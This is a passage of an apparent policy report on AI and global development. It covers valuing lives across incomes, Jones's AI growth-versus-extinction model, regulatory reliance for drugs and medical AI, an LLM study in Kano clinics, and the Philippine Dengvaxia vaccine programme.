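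The memo contains both kinds of reasoning. Its first argument is purely about price, since the pollution makes just as many people ill in the low-wage country. The second is a testable claim about how human bodies respond to pollution. The prostate cancer example is also partly about physical harm. If half as many men reach the age at which the disease strikes, the same pollutant will cause roughly half as many cases. That is a reason to halve the estimated harm, but not to value each remaining case at a fraction of an American one.

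One can usually tell the two apart by redoing the calculation in lives instead of money. The case for RotaShield in poorer countries still holds, but the memo's first argument fails because moving the waste saves no lives.

### What the value of a statistical life measures

The value of a statistical life is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their own risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 for a measure that prevents, on average, one death among them in the coming year. Together they would pay $10 million, which is the value of a statistical life in that group. The figure does not mean anyone would accept $10 million to die.

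Economists estimate the value of a statistical life either by surveying people about what they would pay for a given reduction in risk or by looking at how much more employers have to pay for dangerous work. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) currently uses a central figure of $14.1 million, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million (Kearsley, 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). The Department of Transportation (DOT) uses $14.2 million, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it keeps up to date.

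Many people find any such price offensive, but leaving it out also has consequences. In January 2026 the EPA said it would stop putting money values on certain health effects of ozone and fine particles because the estimates were too uncertain. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026) points out that the analysis then gives those effects no money value, but may still count the cost of controlling the pollution in dollars.

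### Transferring the price to a poorer country

Most poorer countries have no reliable estimate of their own. Robinson, Hammitt and O’Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, searched for studies from 172 countries that had been low- or middle-income at some point in the previous 20 years. They found 26 usable ones from 15 countries, none of which was still low-income. Analysts therefore usually start from a rich country's figure and adjust it for income:

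V(poor) = V(rich) × (income ratio)^elasticity

Here V is the value of a statistical life, and the income ratio is average income in the poorer country divided by average income in the richer one. The elasticity is the percentage by which V changes when income changes by 1%. At an elasticity of 1, if one country has half the income of another, its V is also half as large.

The table starts from the HHS figure and applies the formula to a country with one-thirtieth of US income. The last column assumes that the American V equals about 162 years of average income, the ratio Robinson and colleagues calculated for 2015.

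| Setting | Value of a statistical life | Payment for a 1-in-10,000 cut in the risk of death | Share of a year's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $14.1 million | $1,410 | 1.6% |
| Poorer country, elasticity 0.5 | $2.6 million | $257 | 8.9% |
| Poorer country, elasticity 1 | $470,000 | $47 | 1.6% |
| Poorer country, elasticity 1.5 | $86,000 | $9 | 0.3% |

An elasticity of about 0.5 fits comparisons among Americans fairly well. But Hammitt and Robinson (2011), in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life*, say that elasticities in this range look nonsensical for people with far smaller incomes. The table shows why, since a family that spends most of its money on food will not give up a month's income to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk.

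The choice between elasticities of 1 and 1.5 is harder. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, analysed 953 estimates from 68 studies of wages and dangerous work. Outside the United States the elasticity was slightly above 1, but not statistically distinguishable from it, so they used 1. With a US base of $9.6 million, this gave an average value of a statistical life of $107,000 in low-income countries and $6.4 million in high-income ones. Robinson and colleagues took 15 estimates from poorer countries, after excluding those they found implausible, and calculated the elasticities that would reconcile them with the American figure. These ranged from 1.1 to 2.6, with a mean of 1.5.

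Neither estimate rests on much evidence from the poorest countries. India and Pakistan were the only countries in Viscusi and Masterman's sample that were not high-income. When they tried other elasticities, their average value of a statistical life for a low-income country ranged from $931,000 at an elasticity of 0.52 to $1,000 at 2. The top of Robinson and colleagues' range is also hard to believe at very low incomes. In the country in the table, an elasticity of 2.6 would make a statistical life worth about $2,000, which is less than one year's income. Robinson and colleagues reject any estimate below 20 years' income, which would limit the elasticity for this country to about 1.6.

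Even the income ratio is open to dispute. India's average income in 2015 was $1,600 at market exchange rates but $6,060 after adjusting for its lower prices, so the choice of measure can more than triple the result.

The memo's first argument is easy to reproduce with these prices. Suppose that a factory's fumes kill ten people a year wherever it stands. Those deaths cost $141 million in the United States and, at an elasticity of 1, $4.7 million in the poorer country. Moving the factory produces a gain of $136 million a year on paper without saving anyone. The move would still show a gain if worse hospitals and denser housing raised the toll there to 299 deaths a year or, at an elasticity of 1.5, to more than 1,600.

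### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, applied similar reasoning to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk* (2024). In his simplest model a society uses a form of AI that makes everyone richer each year but might also kill everyone. The society chooses how many years to run it before shutting it down for good and living on at the level of consumption it has reached. The model has these parts:

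- c is consumption per person, and g is the rate at which AI makes it grow each year.
- δ is the chance each year that AI causes human extinction.
- u(c) is the wellbeing, or utility, that a person gets from a year of life at consumption c, with death set at zero.
- u′(c) is marginal utility, the extra wellbeing from one more unit of consumption.
- γ is the percentage by which marginal utility falls when consumption rises by 1%.

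Another year of AI adds g × c × u′(c) to each person's utility and puts δ × u(c) at risk. The society should carry on as long as the first amount is larger, which means as long as

δ < g ÷ v(c), where v(c) = u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c))

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. If it rises as people get richer, the risk they should accept for a given rate of growth falls. It rises whenever γ is greater than 1 − 1/v(c), which is always true if γ is at least 1. Intuitively, a rich person would lose an already good life by dying, and their next purchase adds little to it.

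Jones set growth at 10% a year, the extinction risk at 1% a year and the starting value of v at 6. With these values, a modest change in γ, which measures how fast marginal utility declines, greatly changes how long the society should run the AI. With a γ of 1, it runs the AI for 40 years, grows about 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a γ of 2, it stops after four or five years, having accepted a risk of about 4%.

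Jones modelled one society of identical people and did not compare rich countries with poor ones. If we make that comparison with a γ of 1 and his other figures, people at the American level of consumption should accept an extinction risk of up to 1.7% a year in return for 10% growth, and people with one-thirtieth of that consumption should accept up to 3.8%. With a γ of 2, the comparison fails because the formula makes a year of life at the lower level worse than death. Millions of people live at that level and want to go on living, which is good evidence against using the formula there.

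In the model, the money value of a year of life has an income elasticity of γ + 1/v(c), so Jones's condition amounts to an elasticity above 1. Economists call something a luxury when people spend a growing share of their income on it as they get richer, and safety is a luxury in that sense only if the elasticity exceeds 1. At 1.5, someone with one-thirtieth of American income would accept about five and a half times as much risk as an American would for the same percentage rise in income. At exactly 1, Viscusi and Masterman's figure, both would accept the same risk.

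It therefore matters whether people's gains from AI are a percentage of their income or a fixed sum. For a gain of $500, the poorer person would accept 30 times the American's risk even at an elasticity of 1. But the World Bank's economists expect a smaller percentage gain in developing economies at present rates of adoption. If they are right and the elasticity is near 1, Jones's reasoning gives a poorer country no economic reason to accept more risk than the United States.

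Health gains are different. Jones found that if AI also cut ordinary death rates, people would accept much larger extinction risks, even when marginal utility fell quickly, because they would be weighing lives against lives. Like the RotaShield argument, this one doesn't depend on putting a low price on anyone's life.

### Ability to pay and exposure to loss

A person who would pay only $9 for a slightly lower risk of death may want to live just as much as an American who would pay $1,410. She has less money and other urgent uses for it. Joan Martinez-Alier, an ecological economist, summed up the memo's logic as "the poor sell cheap", according to EnvJustice's *Lawrence Summers’ Principle* (2013). The $9 figure helps an analyst judge how she would want her own money spent, but it is misleading to compare it with the American's $1,410 to decide which of them should live near the factory.

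Economists can correct for this by giving more weight to a dollar that reaches a poor person. If a dollar matters 30 times as much to someone with one-thirtieth of the income, the $470,000 in the table becomes $14.1 million again, and the gain from moving the factory disappears. HHS does something similar within the United States by using a population average for the lives of poor Americans instead of a lower price.

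Poor households also have less to fall back on when something goes wrong. An AI service's planting advice might be equally likely to raise or lower a farmer's income by $500. If we assume a γ of 1, a household living on $1,000 a year would find this gamble as bad as a certain loss of $134, while a household on $30,000 would find it as bad as losing $4. In Jones's model, declining marginal utility makes poor people more willing to risk their lives for a higher income, but it should make them less willing to gamble with the income itself. Much of the harm AI could do to a poor household, such as a bad loan or a wrongly stopped benefit, is to its income.

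National averages also conceal large differences in income. In four of the ten studies that reported individual incomes, respondents' average income was more than 50% above or below the national average. At an elasticity of 1.5, the value of a statistical life for a person with half the average income is 35% of the value for a person with the average income. A planner who followed the memo's logic inside a poor country would therefore put the waste next to its poorest district, while the fee for accepting it might go to the treasury or to a landowner in the capital.

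### When safety spending harms the poor

Economists have a good reply to some of this. Robinson and colleagues point out that money spent on reducing one risk can't be spent on anything else, and that it would be "nonsensical" to expect people with very different incomes to make the same choice. A ministry that used the American value would approve a safety rule costing $5 million for each death it prevented. In the country in the table, $5 million is the yearly income of about 1,700 people. If local consumers or taxpayers paid for the rule, they would have less to spend on food, medicine and clean water, and the rule could easily cause more deaths than it prevented. Viscusi and Masterman likewise expect efficient regulation to be stricter in richer countries.

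The reply is convincing when the people a rule protects also pay for it, and it holds even if we count every life equally. It is much weaker when a foreign company would pay. If a waste exporter or an AI developer saves $5 million by skipping a safety measure, the people at risk benefit from that money only if some of it reaches them through wages, compensation or lower prices. Before relaxing a rule because the country is poor, a government should find out who would keep the savings.

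### Trust in AI and consent to its risks

Defenders of the trade in dirty industries argue that an exchange both sides freely accept should leave both better off. But a government usually consents on behalf of people who may never hear of the deal. The Basel ban reflects doubt about this kind of consent, as it forbids the export of hazardous waste even when the receiving government would agree.

Surveys give mixed evidence on whether people in poorer countries have accepted AI's risks for themselves. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne worked with the accounting firm KPMG to survey more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). In emerging economies, 57% of respondents were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced ones. The 2021 Lloyd's Register poll had found the opposite pattern.

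Part of the reason may be that the two surveys reached different people. Gallup interviewed people by telephone or face to face for the earlier poll, while the Melbourne survey ran online and so missed everyone without an internet connection. The Melbourne survey also counted Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are rich, as emerging economies. Its figures are good evidence that internet users in middle-income countries trust AI more than those in rich countries do, but they are weak evidence about people who are offline.

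Trust is also different from consent. People who trust their tap water have not agreed to drink lead. Someone who trusts a medical chatbot probably expects it to be right, so they have not decided to accept its mistakes. People can consent to a risk only if they know roughly what it is and can refuse it. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, only 14% of adults in India and 12% in Kenya had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with about half in the United States. People can also trust AI and still want strict rules. Across all 47 countries, 70% of the Melbourne team's respondents thought that AI needed regulation.

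A majority cannot consent on everyone else's behalf either. If 57% of a country's people would willingly use an AI doctor, the government has a reason to let them, and the other 43% can keep seeing a nurse where one is available. But nobody can opt out of a risk that everyone shares, such as an accident caused by a frontier model, and the support of the 57% is not enough to decide what risk the rest should bear.

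## Drug approval that relies on another country's review

A poorer country can sometimes get a medicine sooner without accepting weaker evidence that it is safe. Part of the wait for a new drug comes from its regulator reviewing the same files that a rich country's regulator has already examined. Reliance means that a regulator uses another regulator's assessment in reaching its own decision. If a repeat review would have found nothing new, skipping it loses no protection. A country that uses reliance well can therefore avoid some of the trade-off between speed and safety that people arguing about AI precaution take for granted.

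### How reliance works

A drug company usually applies first to a well-funded authority such as the FDA or the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the European Union's drug regulator. That authority becomes the reference regulator. Its staff examine the trial data, check manufacturing quality and judge whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The company then sends the same dossier to the poorer country's regulator, along with the reference regulator's assessment reports.

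The relying regulator first checks that the product is the same in all essential respects as the one the reference regulator approved. In a verification review it does little more than that. In an abridged review it also assesses local conditions, such as whether a tablet will remain stable in the climate. Five of the six southern African regulators in *Evaluation of the Review Models and Approval Timelines of Countries Participating in the Southern African Development Community* also consider the national pattern of disease, local medical practice and patients' unmet needs. The relying regulator can then approve the drug, refuse it or restrict its use.

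After approval, the relying country has to do its own monitoring of the drug. WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) advises regulators to use other authorities' work wherever possible and to concentrate on what no foreign authority can do for them, such as tracking side effects, policing the market and overseeing local factories and distributors. The need for such monitoring became clear in the Philippines, where a danger of the dengue vaccine Dengvaxia emerged after hundreds of thousands of children had received it.

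Under WHO's definition of reliance, quoted in *Evaluation of the impact of reliance on the regulatory performance* (Danks, Semete-Makokotlela and colleagues, 2023), a regulator that relies on another's review "remains independent, responsible and accountable for the decisions taken". Under automatic recognition, by contrast, one country's approval takes effect in another without further assessment. This is faster, but it leaves nobody in the importing country responsible for checking whether the drug suits its patients.

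### The main routes

One of the main routes uses reviews by the World Health Organization (WHO). Its prequalification programme assesses medicines, vaccines and tests for UN agencies and other aid buyers, and checks whether they suit conditions in poorer countries. Under its collaborative registration procedure, WHO shares its reports with national regulators, which aim to decide within 90 days whether to register a product. By 2018 the procedure had led to 403 drug registrations and involved 36 countries and a group of 15 Caribbean nations, according to *The World Health Organization Prequalification Program and Clinical Pharmacology in 2030*. A version for diagnostic tests now has 41 participating regulators, and WHO reports that decisions on 38 products took an average of 71 days.

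The EMA ordinarily assesses whether a medicine is right for Europeans. Since 2004 it has also had a procedure, known as Article 58, for medicines intended for use outside the EU. Working with WHO, it judges the benefits and risks for the people who would take the medicine, and it issues a scientific opinion instead of a European licence. National regulators can use these opinions under the WHO (2018) procedure for sharing trusted regulators' reports.

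A favourable opinion doesn't guarantee quick use. The EMA backed the malaria vaccine RTS,S in July 2015, but WHO wanted pilot programmes in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi first. It did not recommend wide use among African children until October 2021.

India has taken a narrower step. In August 2024 its drug regulator named the United States, Britain, Japan, Australia, Canada and the EU as places whose approval can excuse a company from testing a drug on Indian patients first. The waiver covers gene and cell therapies, drugs for rare diseases, pandemics or special defence purposes, and drugs that are a significant advance on existing treatment. The company must still apply to the Indian regulator and generally promise a study in India after launch. A drug that merely matches existing treatment does not qualify, which makes sense because patients lose little by waiting for it.

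The African Medicines Agency, which the African Union's members created by treaty, aims to spare companies from applying separately in 55 countries. The treaty came into force in November 2021, according to EMA's *African Medicines Agency (African Union)*, and the agency began operating in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2025. By July 2026, 33 of the 55 member states had ratified the treaty, but South Africa, which has one of the continent's more capable regulators, had not.

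In *Africa's New Medicines Regulator Wants to be More than Another Approval Channel*, Adepoju (2026) interviewed Delese Mimi Darko, director general of the African Medicines Agency. She said the agency would concentrate on vaccines, complex products and tools against diseases such as malaria and tuberculosis, and leave products like paracetamol to national authorities. Those authorities will also have to check that imported products match what the agency approved, and monitor their safety. The agency has not published a detailed budget.

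East Africa's experience suggests that sharing a review may not speed up approval if each country still issues its own licence. Regulators there have reviewed applications jointly since 2012. According to *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry*, the joint review took a median of 372 days, of which companies spent 170 answering questions. National regulators were then supposed to issue licences within three months, but some took more than a year. Many companies concluded that it was quicker to apply to each country separately.

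### How much time reliance saves

*Low- and middle-income countries experienced delays accessing new essential medicines, 1982–2024* (Wouters and Kuha, 2024) tracked the launch of new essential medicines in 75 markets. The median wait after a medicine's first launch anywhere was 2.7 years in high-income countries, 4.5 in upper-middle-income countries, 6.9 in lower-middle-income countries and 8.0 in low-income countries. The gap between richer and poorer countries hardly changed over those four decades, according to a summary of the study by Healthcare Economist (2024).

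Regulators cause only part of this delay. *Speeding Access to Vaccines and Medicines in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Ahonkhai, Martins and colleagues, 2016) studied 205 vaccines and medicines that WHO had prequalified between 2009 and 2012. Typically, four to seven years passed between the first application anywhere and the last approval among 20 sub-Saharan countries. National regulators accounted for one or two of those years, often because they repeated work that others had done.

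Companies were even slower. A median of 78 months passed between a manufacturer's first and last applications for the eight vaccines in the study, and 52 months for new drugs. Manufacturers left many poor countries until late because their markets were small and each had its own requirements. Even countries that host a drug's clinical trials can wait a long time for it. The medical news outlet AJMC (2025) reported that, among these countries, poorer ones were less likely than richer ones to authorize the drug within five years of its American approval.

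South Africa provides some of the most detailed figures on how much time reliance saves. Its drug regulator inherited about 16,000 applications when it opened in 2018. Danks and colleagues, several of whom worked there, compared abridged and full reviews of new medicines between August 2019 and December 2022. The sample included 50 abridged and 27 full reviews of clinical data, and 43 abridged and 29 full reviews of manufacturing data. The median time to authorization was 446 days for an abridged review and 619 for a full one.

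| Regulator and products | Without reliance | With reliance |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa, new medicines, 2019–2022 | 619 days | 446 days |
| Zimbabwe, all products, 2019 | 624 days | 272 days for an abridged review, 126 for WHO-prequalified products |
| African countries, a meningitis vaccine | 6 to 34 months | 15 to 25 months |

These comparisons probably overstate the benefits of reliance. In South Africa, an application qualified for an abridged review only if the company supplied a foreign regulator's report, and drugs that had already passed a strict review may have been easier to approve anyway. In *Evaluation of the Regulatory Review Process in Zimbabwe*, the full reviews covered generics and similar products that no reference authority had approved, and the 126-day figure is based on only seven products.

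The meningitis vaccine allows a fairer comparison because every country was considering the same product. *Regulatory Pathways That Facilitated Timely Registration of a New Group A Meningococcal Conjugate Vaccine* reports that the four countries using WHO's expedited review took longer than several using their own procedures. Burkina Faso, which used its national procedure with WHO's help, registered the vaccine in three months. It was one of the first countries due to introduce the vaccine, so its government had a strong reason to act, and it was evidently able to do so quickly under its own rules.

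Reliance also doesn't make up for a shortage of staff. South Africa's regulator expected reliance to reduce the backlog of generic drugs, but *Regulatory registration timelines of generic medicines in South Africa* found that it didn't. Danks and colleagues report that the inherited backlog was gone by December 2022, after the regulator also brought in extra money and expertise and adopted lighter checks for low-risk products.

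The savings are still large enough to matter. South Africa's saving of 173 days is about a quarter of the 1.8-year gap between upper-middle-income and rich countries in Wouters and Kuha's data. Zimbabwe's best case, a saving of 498 days, is about a third of the 4.2-year gap for lower-middle-income countries. Much of the remaining gap depends on when companies choose to apply, which reliance can affect only indirectly, by making it easier to apply.

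### What another regulator cannot decide

Assessments of manufacturing quality transfer well from one country to another. A factory that is clean enough for American patients is also clean enough for Zambian patients, provided that Zambia's supply comes from the same production line. Checking that the product is the same can expose companies that lower their standards for poorer buyers. Ahonkhai and colleagues found that generics makers usually met international standards when applying to rich countries but often sent WHO weaker applications.

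Trial data also transfer fairly well, but only for the kinds of patients and conditions in the trial. One tuberculosis treatment was unusable in Africa because its manufacturer had not tested it in people with HIV, who make up a large share of African tuberculosis patients. Some vaccine makers had tested their vaccines on a different dosing schedule from the one poorer countries use.

The final judgement on benefit and risk transfers least well between countries, because it depends on how common the disease is, what other treatments patients could get and how well hospitals can deal with side effects. A reference regulator may approve a drug that is safe only with regular blood tests, which a rural clinic cannot provide. It may also be too cautious for a country with more of the disease, as American regulators' handling of RotaShield showed. Countries that rely on its reviews get faster approvals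 but also adopt this caution.

A regulator that relies on another country's review may use the other regulator's data and still reach the opposite conclusion. But it needs staff who can defend that decision in public, and a manufacturer that is still willing to sell the product.

### Reliance for medical AI

Many countries regulate software as a medical device if it diagnoses or treats patients, so reliance could in principle cover medical AI too. In 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, where national regulators agree on common guidance, published a playbook on reliance for devices. It presents reliance as a way to cope with increasingly complex products while regulators' resources are stretched (IMDRF, 2026). The forum's 2025 principles for machine learning in devices call for data representative of the intended patients and for monitoring after launch.

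HealthAI, a non-profit agency in Geneva, runs a network in which regulators share safety warnings about medical AI and information on how it performs in use. Britain's medicines regulator joined in 2025. Sharing this information is useful, but it falls well short of accepting each other's reviews. WHO publishes a list of drug regulators that others can trust, and in late 2025 it was still discussing whether to extend the list to medical devices.

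Tuberculosis screening is the closest working example. WHO recommended software that reads chest X-rays in 2021, and by 2025 several commercial products had passed its independent tests. A health ministry can use those results without repeating the tests, but it needs other evidence to decide whether to buy the software. According to the World Bank, an Indian government assessment found one such product more accurate and cheaper than the radiologists who would otherwise have read the images. In Nigerian screening camps, adding such software to a symptom check found only eight more cases and raised costs considerably.

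AI software can change far more easily than a drug. *Improving the efficiency of the regulatory approvals of HIV in vitro diagnostics* explains that WHO's collaborative procedure for diagnostic tests requires the product to stay fundamentally the same, including its design, regulatory version and intended use. A chatbot's developer may replace the underlying model several times a year, in which case an approval of last year's version would provide little information about the one a nurse is using today.

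The FDA partly addresses this by approving a plan for future changes along with the product, so the developer can update the model within agreed limits. A regulator that relies on the FDA's review would need to see that plan and be told about each update. Neither arrangement helps with a general-purpose chatbot that patients consult about their symptoms, because its developer may never have applied to have it approved as a medical device.

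**Language and local practice.** A model that performs well in English may do much worse in Hausa or Kinyarwanda. In a World Bank survey, more than three-quarters of low- and lower-middle-income economies named limited AI support for local languages as an important barrier. A model that handles the language well still needs usable input. Researchers in Rwanda tried to base referral decisions on recordings of consultations, but nearly a quarter were inaudible or incomplete. A related gap is that few existing tests reflect local diseases, equipment and guidelines. *IyàwóBench* (2026), a set of test cases for AI on fevers in Nigerian primary care, is an attempt to fill it.

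### A second opinion in Kano

The Nigerian finding about unnecessary laboratory tests, which Gill cites in his foreword, shows how much can depend on local practice. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, at two private clinics in Kano. In 660 visits, a community health worker examined the patient, drafted a care plan and revised it after reading the model's comments. A doctor then examined the same patient independently and provided the treatment. Later the doctor assessed both versions of the health worker's plan without knowing which was which.

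The researchers had written the model's instructions partly to discourage excessive testing, but tests that the doctors considered unlikely to be useful rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients. The comments reduced malaria tests from 54% of eligible patients to 50%, which was an improvement because under 3% had malaria. But urine tests rose from 8% to 12% and anaemia tests from 9% to about 15%, with no significant increase in the number of cases found.

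The doctors are an imperfect standard for comparison, since they too missed nearly all the patients with anaemia. Two extra tests per 100 patients would be a small drawback if the model improved care in other ways, but there was little sign that it did. The doctors found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the model's advice did not significantly reduce that share.

Nobody has established why the model recommended these tests. Gill blames training data from wealthy countries, but the study did not test that explanation. The World Bank's economists also point out that the model was given only the health worker's notes, with no information about which diseases were common locally at that time of year.

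Another of the study's findings is a problem for anyone who would approve such a tool from documents alone. Doctors from a university and a teaching hospital in Kano read the notes on 59 selected patients and found that the share of plans with errors fell by 16 percentage points after the model's help. The clinic doctors who had met the same patients saw no significant improvement. The academic doctors had more training and may have noticed benefits that the clinic doctors missed, but a reference regulator in London would know even less about the patients than the academic doctors did.

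The study also shows why a regulator's follow-up should not rely only on users to report problems. Health workers said the model had improved care in 95% of visits and reported an error in only 0.5%, perhaps because they had to explain each error in writing. In an exit survey, more than half said it had sometimes made errors. They followed about a third of its recommendations, but were barely better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's.

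Reliance could still spare a small regulator much of the work on medical AI, such as checking the software's security or its accuracy on standard images. The relying country would need to know which version of the software it was getting, test it with local staff and patients, and make someone responsible for monitoring it afterwards. The test need not take years. Patient visits in the Kano study took four months, although they followed extensive piloting and the study had money from the Gates Foundation and the World Bank.

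Someone also has to plan for the maker going out of business. The digital health company Babylon ended its service in Rwanda in 2023 after collapsing financially, and foreign approval could not have kept the service running.

### Copying a law is different

A government can also copy another jurisdiction's law. This gives a small regulator more work, because its own staff have to classify systems, read developers' documents and investigate violations. Relying on a foreign review reduces the regulator's work, since somebody else has already done much of it.

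The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the usual model. It bans some uses of AI and places heavy duties on high-risk ones in areas such as health, finance and employment. According to the World Bank, six economies outside the EU have passed laws that cover AI across all sectors: Japan, Kazakhstan, South Korea, Taiwan, Uzbekistan and Vietnam. Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Nigeria are debating similar proposals.

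Few of these laws copy the EU's exactly. Japan's has no penalties. South Korea's has duties for high-risk uses but none of the EU's bans. Kazakhstan's follows the EU's risk tiers and adds further duties for highly autonomous systems.

In June 2026 the Council of the European Union approved a delay to the high-risk duties, the most demanding part of the EU's own AI law, until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into other products. Industry had pressed for changes, and the technical standards companies would need were late. More than 40 civil-society groups objected to the wider reform package because they feared it would weaken fundamental rights.

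A country that copied the EU AI Act's high-risk rules early may have to enforce them before the EU does. It would then have no European enforcement to learn from and few European assessments under the Act to rely on. Medical devices are a partial exception, since the EU already reviews many of them under older rules.

World Bank economists warn against adopting another country's best practices without the capacity to enforce them, which they call "isomorphic mimicry". They assessed 53 economies and found that data protection laws were often sound on paper but that enforcement fell short in every income group. Italy, for instance, has not managed to collect a €20 million fine from the American facial recognition company Clearview AI, and regulators in low-income countries have far less money for such cases.

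Governments with small regulators can often do more with laws they already have. In 2023 Kenya's data protection commissioner suspended Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises for digital identification. In January 2026 the Philippines used a 2012 cybercrime law to block Grok, a chatbot that people were using to make sexual images of others without their consent. It lifted the ban five days later, after the developer, xAI, added safeguards. In both cases officials acted against one product over a specific harm, which is far easier for a small agency than classifying every AI system in the country.

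## The dengue vaccine in the Philippines

With RotaShield, poorer countries lost lives by going without a vaccine. The Philippines instead moved quickly with Dengvaxia, the first licensed dengue vaccine, and gave it to more than 830,000 children within two years of its first approval in any country. The vaccine probably prevented far more severe illness among these children than it caused, but the programme collapsed and many parents lost confidence in vaccines against other diseases.

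### What the government knew in 2016

Dengue is a viral disease spread by mosquitoes. Many infections cause no symptoms, but severe cases can involve bleeding, organ failure and shock. The French drug company Sanofi tested its dengue vaccine, Dengvaxia, in two large trials across ten countries in Asia and Latin America, including the Philippines. Over the first 25 months, vaccinated children aged 9 to 16 had 93% less severe dengue than children on a placebo, according to *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees* (Flasche, Wilder-Smith and colleagues, 2019). But among children aged 2 to 5, the vaccinated group had more hospital admissions for dengue over three years, though the difference could have been due to chance.

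Regulators licensed the vaccine only for people aged nine and over. The Philippine government bought 3.55 billion pesos' worth in 2015, and in April 2016 the health department began vaccinating schoolchildren in the regions with the most dengue. WHO recommended the vaccine only for places where at least 70% of the target age group had already caught the virus. Estimates for the Philippine children ranged from 80% to 85%, so the country seemed suitable.

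Nobody knew whether the youngest children had done worse because of their age or because fewer of them had already caught dengue. *Is new dengue vaccine efficacy data a relief or cause for concern?* points out that the trials could not separate the two explanations, because Sanofi had taken blood before vaccination from only some participants. If the lack of earlier infection was the cause, the age limit would reduce the danger without removing it, since some nine-year-olds had never caught dengue either.

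The Asian trial had already produced a weak warning sign about older children. In its fourth year, 12 vaccinated children aged 9 to 11 went to hospital with dengue, compared with three on a placebo, according to *The Impact of the Newly Licensed Dengue Vaccine in Endemic Countries*. The vaccinated group was about twice as large, so a vaccine with no effect would have produced a split of roughly ten to five. Chance alone would give a split at least as bad as 12 to three about one time in five. But two veteran dengue researchers, Scott Halstead and Philip Russell, saw signs of danger in the trial results and predicted nearly two years in advance that Sanofi would have to restrict the vaccine, according to CIDRAP's *Sanofi restricts dengue vaccine but downplays antibody enhancement*.

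### A vaccine that can act like a first infection

On 29 November 2017, Sanofi (2017) announced that the vaccine worked differently in people who had never caught dengue. The company had used a new blood test that could largely distinguish the body's response to the vaccine from its response to a natural infection, which let it infer from samples taken after the third dose which children had caught dengue before their first dose. Sanofi proposed that doctors stop vaccinating people who had never had dengue. The Philippines suspended its programme after about 420,000 children had received one dose, 49,000 two and 370,000 all three.

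Dengue has four types, and a second infection, with a different type from the first, is the most likely to be severe. Antibodies from the first infection can attach to the new type without disabling it, and may help it enter cells. The likely mechanism is that the vaccine can act like a silent first infection in a child who has never caught dengue, so the child's first real infection behaves like a second one. In a child who has already had one infection, the vaccine takes the place of the dangerous second infection without making the child ill.

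In its 2021 recommendations, *Dengue Vaccine*, the American vaccine advisory committee considered the silent-infection theory the most likely explanation. A Sanofi spokesperson had resisted it in 2017, and some researchers suggested instead that the vaccine lacked dengue proteins needed for a protective response. The trial data fit the theory fairly well, because vaccinated children with no earlier infection had about the same risk as unvaccinated children who had already caught dengue once.

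Among previously infected children aged 9 to 16, vaccination cut the five-year risk of being hospitalized with dengue by 79% and the risk of severe dengue by 84%. Among children of the same age with no earlier infection, it was estimated to raise those risks by 41% and 144%. These increases are very uncertain because few children in that group fell ill, and the data are compatible with no increase. When Sanofi's analysts included children as young as two, the increases were larger and statistically significant.

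### Gains and harms in 100,000 children

Flasche and colleagues applied the trial results to the Philippines, assuming that 85% of the vaccinated children had already caught dengue. By their slightly different measure of risk, vaccination raised hospital admissions by 44% and severe dengue by 132% in children who had not been infected before.

The table converts their ratios to numbers of children. It assumes that 1% of never-infected, unvaccinated children go to hospital with dengue within five years, which is the American committee's rounded trial figure. For severe dengue, it uses Sanofi's estimate that vaccination added 0.2 percentage points to the five-year risk in never-infected children.

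| Per 100,000 children, over five years | Hospital cases without vaccine | Hospital cases with vaccine | Severe cases without vaccine | Severe cases with vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85,000 previously infected | 1,462 | 292 | 355 | 57 |
| 15,000 never infected | 150 | 216 | 23 | 53 |
| All | 1,612 | 508 | 378 | 110 |

For each hospital case the vaccine causes, it prevents about 18, and for each severe case it causes, it prevents about ten. On these ratios, it would reduce severe dengue overall wherever more than about 36% of the children had already caught the virus. For 830,000 children, the table implies about 2,500 severe cases prevented and 250 caused. Those totals are much less certain than the ratios, because the amount of dengue varied widely between trial sites and more than half of the Filipino children never had all three doses.

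### How a favourable total could still fail

Even if the table's predictions were right, about 900 of the 830,000 vaccinated children would get severe dengue within five years. Their parents would know that their child had been vaccinated against dengue and then nearly died of it. The vaccine would be responsible for roughly a quarter of these cases, but no doctor could tell which ones. As with RotaShield, the families of children the vaccine had protected would not know that it had helped them.

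Dengvaxia also harmed a different group of children from the one it helped. A blood test could have identified most of the children it put at risk, whereas nobody could have predicted which infants would develop a blocked bowel from RotaShield. Parents whose child had never caught dengue had good reason to object that the programme had endangered their child for the sake of others.

Loss of trust could then cancel the gain by increasing deaths from other diseases. If one in 20 severe dengue cases is fatal, the programme would save about 110 lives, after subtracting the deaths it caused. If measles kills one in 100 children who catch it, 11,000 extra measles cases would cancel that gain. Both death rates are assumptions, but they suggest that a small fall in routine vaccination might be enough.

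### Deaths alleged and deaths attributed

Many Filipinos came to believe that Dengvaxia had killed children, and news reports often treated a death after vaccination as a death from the vaccine. The trials cannot confirm or refute this directly, since no participants died of dengue. Flasche and colleagues speculate that the vaccine prevented about ten deaths for each one it caused, and that it caused about 28% of dengue deaths among vaccinated children. They warn that such figures cannot establish what killed a particular child.

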